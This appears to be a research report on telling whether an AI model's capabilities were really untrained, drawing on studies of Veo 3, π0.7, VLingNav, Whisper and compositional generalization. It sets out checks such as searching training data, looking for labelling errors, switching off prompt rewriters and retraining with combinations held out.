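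Veo 3 did best on short, simple problems. It could pick out a large, distinct object in a scene, follow a path with few branches, and show a plausible reflection. It failed almost every attempt at long paths with many branches. When it counted objects, they often moved or changed before it finished. It missed the right place to click on a computer screen and sometimes added new icons. In a test of handling objects, it produced a new cucumber instead of using the one in the picture. In geometry problems, it often kept drawing after the construction was complete, which fits the tendency to keep moving that Google's researchers had noticed.

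Guo and colleagues conclude that video models are "not yet reliable" at solving such problems on their own, though they may be useful alongside a dedicated reasoning model. This is less of a conflict with the Google study than it seems, because Google's researchers were mainly asking whether Veo 3 could ever solve a task, while the university group was asking whether anyone could depend on it. Google's researchers also list many failures, including tying a knot, folding laundry and following arrows that show which way a ball should move. An evaluator looking for hidden capabilities first needs to know whether a model can ever solve a task, and six attempts are too few to rule that out, since a model that solves a problem 14% of the time has about a 40% chance of failing six times in a row.

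Both studies found that Veo 3 struggles with longer tasks. The mazes it solved were small, and it made more errors as the number of steps grew. An evaluator could reasonably infer from these results that Veo 3 has real but unreliable abilities in perception and image editing, and only a rudimentary ability to plan.

Later tests cover newer models and suggest the same uneven pattern. *V-ReasonBench* (2025) compares six systems, including Veo 3.1 and OpenAI's Sora 2, and finds clear strengths and limitations in each area of reasoning, along with recurring hallucinations specific to video. It judges the answer by the last frame, which is efficient but ignores how the model got there. *Beyond the Last Frame* (2025) proposes grading the process as well. This matters in a maze, where a clip can end with the circle on the goal even if the circle passed through a wall. The paper also mentions early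 studies in which better prompts, or further training on correct videos, improved this kind of reasoning, much as a little direct training improved Google's translator.

*MME-CoF-Pro* (2026) extends the university group's approach to Veo 3.1, Sora 2 and several other models, and tests whether text or picture hints help. The scores for Veo 3.1 and a faster version of ByteDance's Seedance are identical in category after category, which looks like a copying error, so the results need checking before anyone uses them to rank the models.

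### The channels of π0.7

The robotics company Physical Intelligence released π0.7, a vision-language-action model, in April 2026. Such models take camera images and a written instruction and produce movements for a robot. Developers usually train them on recordings of people skilfully operating a robot by remote control, each labelled with a short description of the task.

Physical Intelligence also wanted to train on much messier data, including failed attempts, slow attempts, recordings of earlier models and videos of people doing chores. A model trained on all this with only task descriptions would learn a blend of good and bad technique. The company therefore attached much more information to each recording, as Ai, Amin and colleagues describe in *π0.7*. The model learned what careless work looks like and how it is labeled, so the operator can ask for careful work.

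The extra information makes up a large set of conditioning channels:

| Channel | What it contains | How often training left it out |
|---|---|---|
| Task | The whole job, such as "clean the kitchen" | Rate not given |
| Subtask | The next step, such as "open the fridge door" | In 30% of examples with subgoal images |
| Subgoal images | Up to three pictures of the scene a few moments ahead | In 75% of examples |
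| Speed | Length of the recording, in bands of 500 time steps | With all metadata in 15% of examples, and separately in 5% |
| Quality | A score from 1 to 5 | Same as speed |
| Mistake | Whether the robot made an error in this segment | Same as speed |
| Control mode | Whether commands refer to the robot's joints or to the position of its gripper | Never |

The model's main inputs are images from up to four cameras, including some recent frames, and the current positions of the robot's joints. It has about five billion parameters and produces a sequence of 50 small movements each time it runs.

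The published rates of condition dropout imply that the model was trained on most subsets of its channels, though in very unequal amounts. When a training example has every label, the model receives the subtask text without subgoal images in 75% of cases, both in 17.5%, and the images without the text in 7.5%. These rates never remove both at once, so any training with neither would have to come from recordings that lacked a subtask label. If the random dropout choices are independent, all three metadata labels are kept in about 73% of cases.

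The low figure for subgoal images was deliberate, because the model learns to act on them much faster than it learns to act on text. Given a picture of the near future, it only has to work out which movements lead there from the current view.

While the robot is working, a separate model generates the subgoal images. This 14-billion-parameter model started out as a general image generator and editor trained on web data. It takes the current camera view and the subtask, and generates images of how the scene should look when the robot has finished that step. It supplies new images every four seconds, or sooner if the subtask changes. The subtask text comes either from a person or from another model that breaks the job into steps.

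The team always sets the quality label to 5 and the mistake label to false, and asks for a speed that only about 15% of the recordings of that task achieved. If the training data includes no robot recording of a task, no recording pairs that task with a quality label. Asking for the task at top quality is therefore an untrained combination, even though the label appears in training with other tasks.

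The team can also make the labels count for more than they did in training. The model builds each movement by refining random noise in five steps. At each step, the software can calculate one adjustment with the labels, g₁, and another without them, g₀, and then apply

g = g₁ + β(g₁ − g₀)

where β is 1.3, 1.7 or 2.2. This pushes the movement further in the direction that the labels favour. The method, classifier-free guidance, depends on dropout, because a model that had never worked without the labels couldn't supply a sensible g₀. It resembles Park and colleagues' exaggerated colour settings.

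### New tasks for π0.7

Physical Intelligence had many recordings of a small two-armed robot folding laundry, but none of its UR5e system, a pair of long, heavy industrial arms, doing so. The model's training data showed the UR5e system only in other tasks. The published prompt format has no field for the type of robot, so the model has to infer it from the camera images and joint positions.

With subgoal images, π0.7 folded T-shirts on the UR5e successfully 80% of the time. Success required full marks for three folds and for the neatness of the result. People operating the smaller robot that the model learned from often tilt the gripper to pin the cloth against the table, but on the UR5e the model gripped the cloth from directly above, which suits the longer arms better. It could also fold shirts without subgoal images, though less well.

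For comparison, the company recruited ten of its most experienced operators, who averaged 375 hours of remote control. They knew the smaller robot well but had never folded a shirt with the UR5e. Each made three attempts without practice. Ai and colleagues report that the operators succeeded 80.6% of the time and completed 90.9% of the task on average, compared with 85.6% for the model.

The near-identical success rates are imprecise. The operators' 30 attempts cannot produce a rate of 80.6%, since 24 successes would be 80.0% and 25 would be 83.3%, so either the number of attempts or the percentage must be slightly off. The paper doesn't state how many attempts the robot made. Even if the operators succeeded exactly 24 times in 30, their underlying success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 63% to 90%. The data supports the claim that the model folds shirts on this robot most of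 the time, but can't establish that it is as good as the operators, who would presumably also improve with practice.

A second experiment tested π0.7 on the reverse of a task in its training data. The company had recorded robots moving food from a fridge to a microwave, but not from a microwave to a fridge. In this situation, robot models often ignore the instruction and repeat the task they were trained on in that scene. When the team asked π0.7 to move food from the microwave to the fridge, the generated subgoal images were critical to its success.

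The likely reason is that the image generator had learned from the web what food in a fridge looks like, and had no strong bias toward moving it to a microwave. Once the generator had produced an image of the next scene, π0.7 only had to find movements that led there. The ability therefore comes from the two models working together. Testing π0.7 with text alone would have given a misleadingly low result, even though text is the most natural way to give it a task.

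Subgoal images helped the model with unusual descriptions, such as a request for the object one would use to eat soup. On short new tasks, such as pressing the plunger of a French press, wiping a pair of headphones or spinning a desk fan, the model did about equally well with and without them. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a channel that made one task possible will help with another.

The air fryer experiment shows the effect of the subtask channel. Physical Intelligence had made no recordings of a robot cooking with an air fryer, although a search of its data later turned up two episodes of a robot closing one. *π0.7* (2026), the company's announcement accompanying the paper, reports that when the team gave the robot a single instruction to load a sweet potato into the air fryer, it did part of the job after a few false starts but didn't finish.

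A person then talked the robot through the task one step at a time: grasp the handle with the left hand, open the air fryer, pick up the sweet potato with the right hand, put it in, and close the air fryer. The model did much better with this coaching, and subgoal images improved its performance further. It could also unload the air fryer and toast a bagel when given step-by-step instructions, though the company had no recordings of its robots doing either task.

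The coach supplied a workable series of steps, which π0.7 could not derive from the single instruction alone. But the ability to carry out unfamiliar steps on request must come from π0.7, because the company gave the same kind of coaching to two earlier models, π0.5 and π0.6, and they did very poorly.

The team then used the coach's instructions to train the model that writes the subtasks, and the robot performed the task on its own about as well as it had with the coach. They did the same for four other tasks, including the reversed fridge task. None of this required new recordings of anyone operating the robot, because the added training was on text, which is much cheaper. An evaluator who had attributed the coached result to the coach would have underestimated what the system could soon do alone.

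Ai and colleagues report that the model's success rate is 60–80% on unseen tasks or unseen pairings of task and robot, and often exceeds 90% on familiar tasks. All these results come from the company's own tests.

### The effect of labels and varied data

Physical Intelligence attributes π0.7's new abilities to detailed prompts and diverse data. It tested this through ablation, training versions of the model with something left out.

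A version without metadata labels did worse than the full model on all four tasks compared: two kinds of laundry folding, making espresso and assembling boxes. The difference was clearest in successes per hour. Another version, trained with the labels but without the recordings of earlier models at work, also did worse on all four. The full model's performance appears to depend on both the extra data and the labels that sort it.

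In a further experiment, the team graded its human recordings of laundry folding by quality and speed, then made four training sets: the best 30%, 50% and 80%, and the full set. It trained two models on each set, one with metadata and one without. With metadata, performance kept improving as the set grew, even though the average quality of the recordings fell. Without metadata, adding the worse recordings could reduce performance. This fits the company's explanation that the metadata lets the model learn from poor examples without imitating them.

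These experiments all used tasks from the training data, so they show that metadata makes the model better at familiar tasks. They do not directly test whether metadata helps the model combine skills in new ways. Metadata may well help with this indirectly, by allowing the company to train on a wider range of recordings.

The experiment on task diversity comes closer to the question. The team removed the 20% of the robot data with the most varied tasks, trained a new model on the rest, and tested it on short tasks that were absent from the training data. They trained another model after removing a random 20%. Both models had the same amount of data, but the one that lost the varied recordings did much worse. Performance on new tasks therefore depends on the range of tasks in training as well as the number of recordings. Varied data might help because it teaches the model to recombine skills,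 or because it is more likely to contain something close to the test task. This experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

### VLingNav and tracking from a picture

Of the three models, VLingNav has the clearest gap in its training data and the least evidence that it can handle the missing cases. *VLingNav* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a navigation model from ByteDance and Peking University, tested in simulated buildings and on a four-legged robot. The model receives a video stream from the robot's camera, sometimes writes out its reasoning, and predicts the path the robot should take.

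It trained on three tasks. In the first, it searches a building for an object named in text. In the second, it searches for an object shown in a picture. In the third, it follows a moving person described in text. These tasks fill three cells of a two-by-two grid:

| | Goal given in text | Goal given as a picture |
|---|---|---|
| Search for something | trained | trained |
| Follow something that moves | trained | empty |

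The model has no special token for each task, so it has to work out from the instruction whether to search or to follow. Nothing in this design prevents someone from trying a combination of input and task that was not in the training data. Wang and colleagues report that the robot could directly follow a target specified by a picture. It could also search for a target shown in a picture and then follow it, which combines two of the trained tasks.

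The paper makes its claim about following a target from a picture in one sentence, which refers to a figure with example runs on the real robot. It gives no success rate or number of attempts for this ability, but it measures the trained tasks thoroughly. In simulation, the model successfully followed a single person 88.4% of the time, and 67.6% when there were other people distracting it. It found the object shown in a picture 60.8% of the time. On the real robot, the team made ten attempts for each search target and each type of tracking scene, and could easily have made ten more at following a target from a picture.

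Successful example runs can also mislead. A robot that has learned to follow people might follow whoever is in front of it and ignore the picture. To rule this out, a tester would put several people in view, show the robot a picture of one of them, then repeat the trial with a picture of someone else. If the robot changed its target when the picture changed, the picture must be steering it. Matching trials with text descriptions would show how much performance drops when pictures replace text.

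It is still plausible that the model can follow a target specified by a picture. Searching from pictures taught it to match a still image to what the camera sees, and tracking taught it to follow a target once identified. Adding 1.6 million training examples based on general video also improved performance on all three trained tasks. Wang and colleagues credit the transfer to joint training in one shared network, and they found that models trained on a single task did worse than the joint model, even on that task. This is good evidence that the tasks share useful skills, but it does not measure how well the model follows a target specified by a picture. Wang and colleagues also report that the robot could follow moving targets that weren't human, although it had trained only on people, but again they give no success rate.

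### The three cases compared

| | Veo 3 | π0.7 | VLingNav |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channels | First frame and text instruction | Task, subtask, subgoal images, speed, quality, mistake label and control mode | Text or picture of the goal, with the camera's video as main input |
| Trained combinations | Image with text is a normal request; the training data is not public | Many subsets of the channels, through dropout; folding on a smaller robot; fridge to microwave | Searching from text, searching from a picture, and tracking from text |
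| New capability | Edge detection, segmentation, small mazes and other visual tasks | Folding shirts on the UR5e, moving food from microwave to fridge, and loading an air fryer with coaching | Tracking a target shown in a picture |
| Strength of evidence | Strong that it sometimes works: 18,384 clips, and separate tests by Guo and colleagues. Weaker that the tasks were untrained, with no reported search of the data | Moderate: measured results and comparisons with earlier models, but all from the company, and no trial count for the robot's shirt folding | Weak: one sentence and example runs, with no success rate or number of attempts |

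## How to check that a capability was really untrained

When developers say that a model never trained on a task, they usually mean that nobody deliberately collected examples of it. Examples can still enter the training data through scraped web pages, outside datasets or labeling mistakes. An evaluator can check the claim in five steps, starting with a search of the training data and ending with retraining a model if the budget allows.

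### Search for direct examples

Physical Intelligence hadn't recorded any demonstrations of its appliance tasks, so its researchers wanted to know how π0.7 had learned what an air fryer was. After a lot of searching, Ai and colleagues found two recordings the company had made of a robot closing an air fryer in a home. They also found relevant footage in DROID, a public dataset recorded with a different robot arm.

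None of the recordings the researchers describe shows a robot loading food, and closing the air fryer was only the last of the five steps in the coached test. The model had seen parts of the task, as compositional generalization requires, but the company's search found no example of the whole. This supports a narrower claim than "the model had never seen an air fryer". The researchers think web images and text also contributed, but they couldn't determine how much.

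A search of the labels can miss relevant recordings. One of the two recordings is labeled "push the frying basket into the airfryer", and the other label describes putting the basket on the left side of the counter. A search for "close the air fryer" would have missed both. A good search covers the whole task, each of its steps, the reverse task and the same task on other robots. The developer should publish the search terms along with the result.

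The company's claim about laundry is easier to check than a claim about an air fryer, which could appear unlabelled in the background of any kitchen recording. Every recording comes from a known robot, so the company can list everything its UR5e arms did during data collection and see whether that included folding.

Researchers outside the company that trained a model usually can't search its training data. Peng and colleagues state flatly that Whisper was never trained on translation out of English, but they also say they can't know whether its training data included speech that mixes languages. Both points depend on the same secret data, so the first claim also deserves caution.

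### Look for labelling errors

Peng and colleagues' claim relies on OpenAI's language filter, which used one program to identify the spoken language and another to identify the written one. When the languages differed, the filter turned the audio and transcript into a translation example if the transcript was in English and dropped the pair otherwise.

The filter made at least one large mistake. Whisper scored only 13 BLEU on translation from Welsh, although its training data supposedly contained 9,000 hours of Welsh speech with English translations. That is about 7% of all its translation data, and more than it had for French, Spanish or Russian. Radford and colleagues found that most of this data was actually English speech with English captions. The audio program had mistaken the English speech for Welsh, so the rule for English transcripts classified it as translation data.

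This mistake couldn't have taught Whisper to translate out of English, but a similar one could have. Suppose the filter received an English video with German subtitles. It would drop the pair if the audio program correctly identified the English. But if the program misidentified the English as German, the languages would appear to match, and the pair would become an example of German transcription. OpenAI also took its language markers from the audio program, so the example would combine English speech, the German marker, the transcription marker and German text. Peng and colleagues used this same combination to make Whisper translate.

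It is not known whether such examples exist, because neither team tested for them. English interviews inside German programmes could also have passed the filter if OpenAI applied it to whole files before cutting them into 30-second segments. The description of the filter doesn't include the order of these steps.

When Ma and colleagues had Whisper translate speech into Chinese, it scored lower on English than on French, German or Japanese. This suggests that leaked examples aren't the main explanation. Chinese subtitles are presumably much more common online for English videos than for French ones, so leaked examples should have helped English most. Ma and colleagues suggest instead that Whisper learned to handle text in many languages by transcribing them. OpenAI could settle the question by running a better language detector over the recordings marked as German and counting how many are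 in English.

### Count accidental examples

Ordinary web text contains examples of many tasks, even if the labels are perfect. *Searching for Needles in a Haystack* (Briakou, Cherry and Foster, 2023) measured this for translation in PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter language model from Google. PaLM could translate although Google hadn't deliberately given it translation examples.

The researchers used a program to tag the language of every token and picked out passages that contained both English and another language. They then compared the sentences within each passage, using a model that places sentences with similar meanings close together, and counted the closest matches as translations.

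Only 1.4% of the passages in PaLM's training data were bilingual, and only 0.34% contained a translated sentence. But the dataset was so large that this came to more than 30 million sentence pairs, with some in each of the 44 languages studied. Briakou and colleagues conclude that none of these languages is truly zero-shot for translation. The real total is probably higher, because they counted only whole sentences translated to or from English.

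The accidental translation pairs were also good training data. A French-to-English system trained on 3.3 million of them scored 37.3 BLEU, compared with 38.1 for a system trained on the same number of pairs from a standard translation dataset.

Looking at the examples can also improve a test. Many of the accidental translations introduced the French text with "Français:" rather than "French:". Prompting PaLM with each language's own name for itself raised its average score for translation out of English from 31.1 to 45.0 on chrF, a measure based on matching characters. The score rose mainly because PaLM wrote in the requested language much more often.

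Finding examples of a task in the training data doesn't prove that the model learned the task from them. *Just Go Parallel* (2025) reports that models trained without deliberate translation data were more likely to translate a word correctly if it had appeared with its translation by accident. That suggests the examples help, although such words may also be easier for other reasons. In another experiment, all the translation data came at the start of training, and the model lost the ability to translate once training moved on to other text. A model can therefore train on many examples of a task and still be unable to do it at the end.

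### Rule out help from another component

A commercial product often contains more than one model, and a tester may credit the wrong one. A language model rewrites Veo 3's prompts and may have solved some of the tasks itself, so Wiedemer and colleagues gave the starting images for three key tasks to Gemini 2.5 Pro alone. Gemini couldn't reliably solve the mazes, complete the symmetrical patterns or plan the robot's route.

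This makes it likely that the video model contributed substantially to solving those three tasks. Dozens of other tasks remain unchecked, and Gemini 2.5 Pro may not be the model that rewrites the prompts. Even a rewriter that can't solve a maze might help by describing it in words.

Switching the rewriter off is a better test. In *Thinking with Video*, Tong, Mou and colleagues (2025) found that OpenAI's video generator Sora 2 correctly answered 98.9% of a set of school mathematics problems, judged by the answer spoken in the video. They suspected that it had memorised the problems, so they changed the numbers, and it scored 100%. This result made memorisation unlikely, but it didn't show which part of the system was doing the mathematics.

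Sora 2 has no setting to disable its rewriter, so the researchers tested Wan 2.5, a video generator that does have one. On the same kind of problem, Wan 2.5 showed the right answer in its last frame 78.4% of the time with the rewriter on, and got none right with it off. The researchers suspect that Sora 2 works the same way. Of the videos they examined for 115 problems Sora 2 had answered correctly, only 14% showed fully correct working.

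A rewriter could also help by making the instructions clearer, without solving anything. Chu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Pixel is All You Need*, separated these possibilities. They gave image and video generators a picture of a card with a question and an empty answer box, plus a fixed instruction to complete the task. They then repeated the test with a rewriter, and again with the rewritten prompt after removing only the answer from it. These are the percentages of correct answers for three of the generators:

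| Prompt | MiniMax-H3 (video) | Qwen-Image-2.1 | FLUX.3-klein |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rewriter | 1.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| With rewriter | 98.3 | 86.0 | 83.4 |
| Rewritten prompt without the answer | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The generators were copying an answer that the rewriter had already worked out. Chu and colleagues couldn't run the full test on closed systems such as GPT-Image-2.5, which answered 98% of questions correctly, because outsiders can't switch off or edit their rewriters. The results also apply only to questions written on a card. A video model could contribute much more to solving a maze, which is easier to solve by drawing than by describing.

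### Hold the combination out and retrain

The most direct way to learn whether a model needs certain examples is to train it without them. Shao, Tang and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining*, using models with 1.35 billion parameters, each trained on English and one other European language. When they removed every document they could find that contained both languages, about 2% of the total, the average translation score fell from 22.3 to 9.8 BLEU.

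Restoring only the documents that contained translations, about a seventh of those removed, brought the score up to 20.2. Restoring the much larger group that mixed languages without translating brought it only to 12.4, so the models' ability to translate came mostly from a tiny number of accidental examples.

Other abilities hardly depended on the bilingual documents. The models could still answer questions in one language about a passage in another nearly as well as before, and their scores on reasoning tests barely changed. Accidental training therefore accounts for most of these models' ability to translate but little of their ability to understand across languages, so an evaluator should check each cross-language ability separately.

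The result may also depend on model size. Briakou and colleagues trained small versions of PaLM with and without the accidental translations. For translation into English from the four best-represented languages, removing them cut the score of a one-billion-parameter model from 12.5 to 5.1 BLEU, but that of an eight-billion-parameter model only from 24.0 to 22.2. A larger model may rely much less on direct examples to learn a capability that a small model can learn only from them.

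Retraining has to start from scratch to give a clear answer. *OpenSeal* (2026) used less compute by continuing to train an existing model. Replacing one side of the translation pairs in this added training with unrelated text in the same Southeast Asian languages lowered the score for translation out of English from 31.12 to 22.03. The difference shows that real translations helped, but the remaining 22 points could come from translations in the original model's training data. *How to Use Parallel Data for Multilingual Pretraining* (2026) avoids this uncertainty by training every model from scratch.

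Nobody outside OpenAI can retrain Whisper, but *Zero-shot Speech Translation* (2021) reports a similar experiment with known data. The model learned to transcribe English speech and to translate English text into German. When the researchers gave it English speech and the German token, it always produced English. Speech had always been paired with English output in training, so the type of input determined the output language and the token had no effect.

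This failure doesn't imply that Whisper had leaked examples. Whisper trained on speech in dozens of languages and had to write each of them, so it couldn't choose the output language just by detecting that the input was speech. A held-out test is informative about another model only if the rest of the training data is similar.

A retraining test also needs a very thorough filter, because a small amount of direct data can be enough to teach the capability. In *Beyond Language Modeling*, Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict what a robot's camera would see after a movement, given four earlier frames and the movement written as text. They kept the total training data at 200 billion tokens and varied the share that was robot navigation. Performance was already competitive at 1%, and larger shares brought negligible gains.

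Most of the ability seems to have come from general training. In a separate comparison, training on 50 billion tokens of navigation data and 50 billion of ordinary video worked better than training on 100 billion of navigation data alone. The same was true of answering questions about pictures, where models trained on 20 billion tokens of such questions and 80 billion of other data beat a model trained on 100 billion tokens of the questions.

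If an evaluator tried to hold out navigation but the filter missed 1% of the examples, the retrained model might do almost as well as the original. The evaluator could wrongly conclude that the model needed no direct examples of navigation. But 1% of this training set is still two billion tokens, so the study doesn't show that two recordings of an air fryer would be enough to teach a robot to use one.

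### What outsiders can establish

Most evaluators have no access to the training data, but they can still do part of each check.

| Check | What an outsider can do | What the result can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Direct examples | Read the developer's description of its data and search any public datasets it names | A match can disprove the claim, but finding nothing proves little |
| Labelling errors | Work out which mistakes the published filter would miss, then test what those mistakes predict | Makes leaked examples more or less likely |
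| Accidental examples | Count examples in a public collection of similar data | A rough estimate of how many the secret data contains |
| Other components | Switch off the rewriter, or test a language model alone | Strong evidence if the product allows the rewriter to be switched off |
| Retraining | Train a smaller model on public data with the combination held out | Whether the capability can arise without examples, but not whether it did in the secret model |

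An outsider may be able to estimate how many accidental translations a model was trained on without counting them. Briakou and colleagues found that the number of passages with translations closely followed the number of ordinary passages in each language (correlation 0.94). If a developer publishes how much text it used in each language, others can therefore make a reasonable guess at how many translations came with it. They also found accidental translations in web pages, books and other sources that many developers use. For any task that people often demonstrate online, it is safer to assume that a model trained on web data has seen examples.

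An evaluator concerned with risk often doesn't need to settle whether a capability was untrained. If a model gives working instructions for a weapon, the danger is the same whether it produced them by combining separate skills or learned them from a forum post in its training data. The evaluator should measure and report the capability in either case.

The origin of a capability matters when the developer chooses a remedy. If the model depends on examples in the training data, removing them and retraining may work. If a rewriter supplies the capability, the developer can restrict the rewriter, but this offers little protection once the generator's weights are public, because anyone can attach another language model.

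Forecasters need to know where a capability came from, because each explanation leads to a different prediction. If the model learned it from hidden examples in its training data, its next capabilities will depend on what else is in that data. If the model combined skills it had learned separately, other untrained combinations may work too, and new skills could add many more. If the capability came from a rewriter, the product could improve whenever its language model does, even with the same video generator.

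A forecaster who attributed Wan 2.5's mathematics to its video generator would have greatly overestimated what video generators could do alone. But video generators may still be able to learn mathematics. Chu and colleagues trained small models that take in and produce only images and have no text component. One with 130 million parameters solved 78.6% of a set of new word problems by writing out the steps in a series of pictures.

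## Why some untrained combinations work and when they appear

Image generators can combine some ideas but not others, often for no obvious reason. Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, asked Stable Diffusion for animals in unusual colours. It recoloured lizards and goldfish, but for a panda it changed the background or the lighting instead. Its training data probably included few oddly coloured pandas, though this is hard to check. The researchers therefore trained small image models on pictures they made themselves, so they knew exactly which combinations were missing.

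### Getting every part right at once

Each picture showed one shape that was a circle or a triangle, red or blue, and large or small. The models trained on four of the eight combinations: a large red circle, and the three shapes that differ from it in only one property. The instruction was a string of three digits, one per property, so a model couldn't fail by misreading words.

Three of the missing combinations differ from the nearest trained one in a single property, and the small blue triangle differs in two. Okawa and colleagues call the number of differing properties the *concept distance*. The models learned combinations in order of this distance, starting with the trained ones and ending with the small blue triangle. By the fourth pass through the data, they produced rough shapes and sizes but still had a strong bias towards red. They could produce blue for the nearer combinations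 at around the twentieth pass, and the small blue triangle appeared suddenly at around the fortieth.

To score a picture, the researchers used three classifiers to estimate the probabilities that its shape, colour and size were right, and multiplied the three together. Multiplying makes steady progress look sudden:

| Success on each part | All three parts right | All ten parts right |
|---|---|---|
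| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.001 |
| 0.7 | 0.34 | 0.03 |
| 0.9 | 0.73 | 0.35 |
| 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.90 |

Guessing is right half the time for a property with two possible values, so a score of 0.125 for getting three such properties all right is no better than chance. If the success rate on each property rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the combined score rises from 0.125 to 0.73. With ten properties, nearly all of the improvement comes after the success rate on each has passed 0.7.

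The multiplication is partly a matter of definition, because the researchers chose to rate pictures by multiplying three scores. The average of those scores rose much more smoothly in the same training run. But someone who wants a small blue triangle has no use for a small red one, so the product is the better measure of success. In this experiment, the product also mostly tracked the colour score, because the models struggled with colour until the end.

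A forecaster can't predict how well a model will do on an untrained combination by multiplying its scores on trained ones. These models could already draw large blue circles while they were still colouring small triangles red when asked for blue. The forecaster would need to multiply the scores for each property within the new combination, and measuring those requires testing the new combination.

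Okawa and colleagues also give a simple model of the timing. Suppose a task needs n separate abilities, and at each training step the model has a probability p of acquiring each one it still lacks. The probability that it has all of them after t steps is

P = (1 − (1 − p)ᵗ)ⁿ

If p is 1%, a model has a 90% chance of having learned one ability after 230 steps, three abilities after 335 and ten after 454. The time needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of abilities, n. A model close to mastering its basic skills could therefore soon gain a very large number of combinations. The formula assumes that models learn each ability independently, never forget it, and need no extra learning to combine abilities. The last assumption fits language models poorly.

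### Abilities that arrive before the prompt works

A model may be able to produce a new combination even when it scores zero on it. In the circle experiment by Park and colleagues, exaggerated colour settings or adjustments inside the network produced the missing small blue circles about 2,000 training steps before the ordinary instruction worked in any run.

The researchers plotted the models' progress in what they call *concept space*, a chart with one axis for each property. When asked for a small blue circle, a model that got both size and colour right would land in the top right corner. The models first moved towards a corner where only one property was right, then turned sharply towards the correct corner.

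The first direction depended on the *concept signal*, which is how much the picture changes when a property changes:

σᵢ = |∂G(z)/∂zᵢ|

Here z is the list of properties, zᵢ is one of them, and G is the process that turns the list into a picture. Park and colleagues strengthened the colour signal by making the red and blue more different, and the size signal by making the large and small circles more different. In both cases, the models needed fewer steps to reach 80% accuracy on that property in the untrained combination.

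Before the turn, the models drew something close to a trained class, a behaviour the researchers call *concept memorization*. When asked for a small blue circle, they tended to draw a small red one if size had the stronger signal and a large blue one if colour did. They took even longer to learn to draw the correct circle when the signals were very unequal. A developer who stopped training at this stage would have a model that seemed unable to combine the two properties.

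The hidden ability appeared at the turn. Revealing it took only a small change in the colour setting for red, green and blue, from (0.4, 0.4, 0.6) to (0.3, 0.3, 0.7). Before the turn, neither exaggerated settings nor internal adjustments revealed it. Classifier-free guidance, the method that strengthens π0.7's labels, also worked only afterwards. These methods therefore seem to have revealed an ability that training had already produced.

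A transplant experiment helps explain the delay. Park and colleagues took the component that processes the instruction from a fully trained model and put it into earlier saved copies of the same model. The ordinary instruction then began working at about the same point in training as the exaggerated settings. The rest of the network could already draw small blue circles by that point, but its own instruction component hadn't yet learned to turn the instruction into a signal the network could use.

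The researchers propose that generative models in general acquire hidden abilities suddenly, and that ordinary prompts can take arbitrarily long to start working. Their tests on photographs of faces give this some support. When the two properties were gender and smiling, the models eventually produced the untrained combination from an ordinary prompt. Ordinary prompts never produced women with hats, but internal adjustments began to do so after about 500,000 training steps.

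These are still simple combinations. Park and colleagues note that their framework assumes each property corresponds to a direction in a concept space, whereas real concepts often form hierarchies or describe relations between objects, such as a person riding a horse.

### Labels that leave something out

Real captions rarely mention everything in a picture. People seldom write "red strawberry", because readers assume strawberries are red. Park and colleagues show an image generator drawing a red strawberry when asked for a yellow one.

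To study why some untrained combinations work, researchers trained models on red circles, blue circles and red triangles, then asked for a blue triangle. When every training label was complete, the models drew one. The researchers then hid the word "red" in some of the labels for red triangles. As they hid it more often, the requested blue triangle came out purple and finally red, because the models had learned redness as part of what "triangle" means.

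Incomplete labels can also leave a model with an ability that ordinary requests don't reliably trigger. When half of the labels lacked the word "red", the ordinary request still failed in three of five runs after 2,000 steps, but an exaggerated colour setting worked in every run after about 1,000 steps.

Missing labels do harm here because they coincide with one kind of picture. π0.7's condition dropout avoids this by removing labels at random. A forecaster therefore needs to know which labels are missing, as well as how many. For example, if a dataset of voice recordings labels accents only when they are unusual, the model may treat the common accent as part of a normal voice.

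### From properties to chains of skills

An image model can set colour and size at the same time, but many combinations of language skills require the model to finish one step and use the result in the next. It is therefore uncertain how far the findings from image experiments apply to language models.

In *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested 12 open models on nine tasks, each combining two simple ones. In one task, an asterisk means "replace each word with its opposite" and a hash sign means "swap the two words". The models could already produce opposites, but they had to learn what the symbols meant from examples in the prompt. Some examples showed one step and others showed the whole task.

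More examples of the whole task helped, but more examples of the separate steps usually made the results worse. The average accuracy of Llama-13B, a language model from Meta, fell by 7.5% when the number of examples for each step rose from 2 to 30. The models often performed just one of the steps. The more examples they had of finding opposites, the more likely they were to find the opposites without swapping. They also relied mainly on the symbols, and less on the words, to identify relevant examples.

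Showing the intermediate result in the whole-task examples helped some models but didn't cure the confusion. The researchers then labelled every example with the step it belonged to, and put question marks where a single-step example had nothing to show. These are the average percentages correct for four of the models, with 30 examples of each step and two of the whole task:

| Model | Plain examples | Intermediate results shown | Steps labelled |
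|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 49.6 | 45.9 | 47.9 |
| DeepSeek distilled 8B | 58.2 | 60.7 | 75.1 |
| Mistral 8x7B | 71.2 | 77.6 | 87.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 77.2 | 92.2 | 91.3 |

Labelling gave the best result for 10 of the 12 models. Many of the failures therefore occurred because the model didn't work out which step an example illustrated. Liu and colleagues didn't test the strongest models of 2025, and today's are stronger still, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems. But the experiment would be easy to repeat on a current model. An evaluator shouldn't assume that more demonstrations of each part will help a model with the whole task.

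### Training on parts or on combinations

Most leading language models now go through reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts problems and training makes the kinds of attempts that earn a reward more likely. The evidence mostly suggests that RL on separate skills does not reliably teach models to combine them. If it did, a forecaster could predict many new abilities from a list of the skills.

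*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of training the same model. One version trained on single operations on data structures, such as inserting a number into a list. The other trained on sequences of operations, each using the result of the previous one. Training problems had lengths of 5 to 10, and test problems had lengths of up to 30.

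Training on sequences improved performance on sequences, and generally preserved or improved performance on single operations. Training on single operations carried over poorly to sequences:

- When a task repeated one operation, it helped slightly.
- When a task mixed insertions and deletions, it helped little or not at all.
- When a task split into branches whose results had to come together at the end, the model did almost perfectly on the single operations, but its accuracy on whole tasks quickly fell to nearly zero as they got longer.

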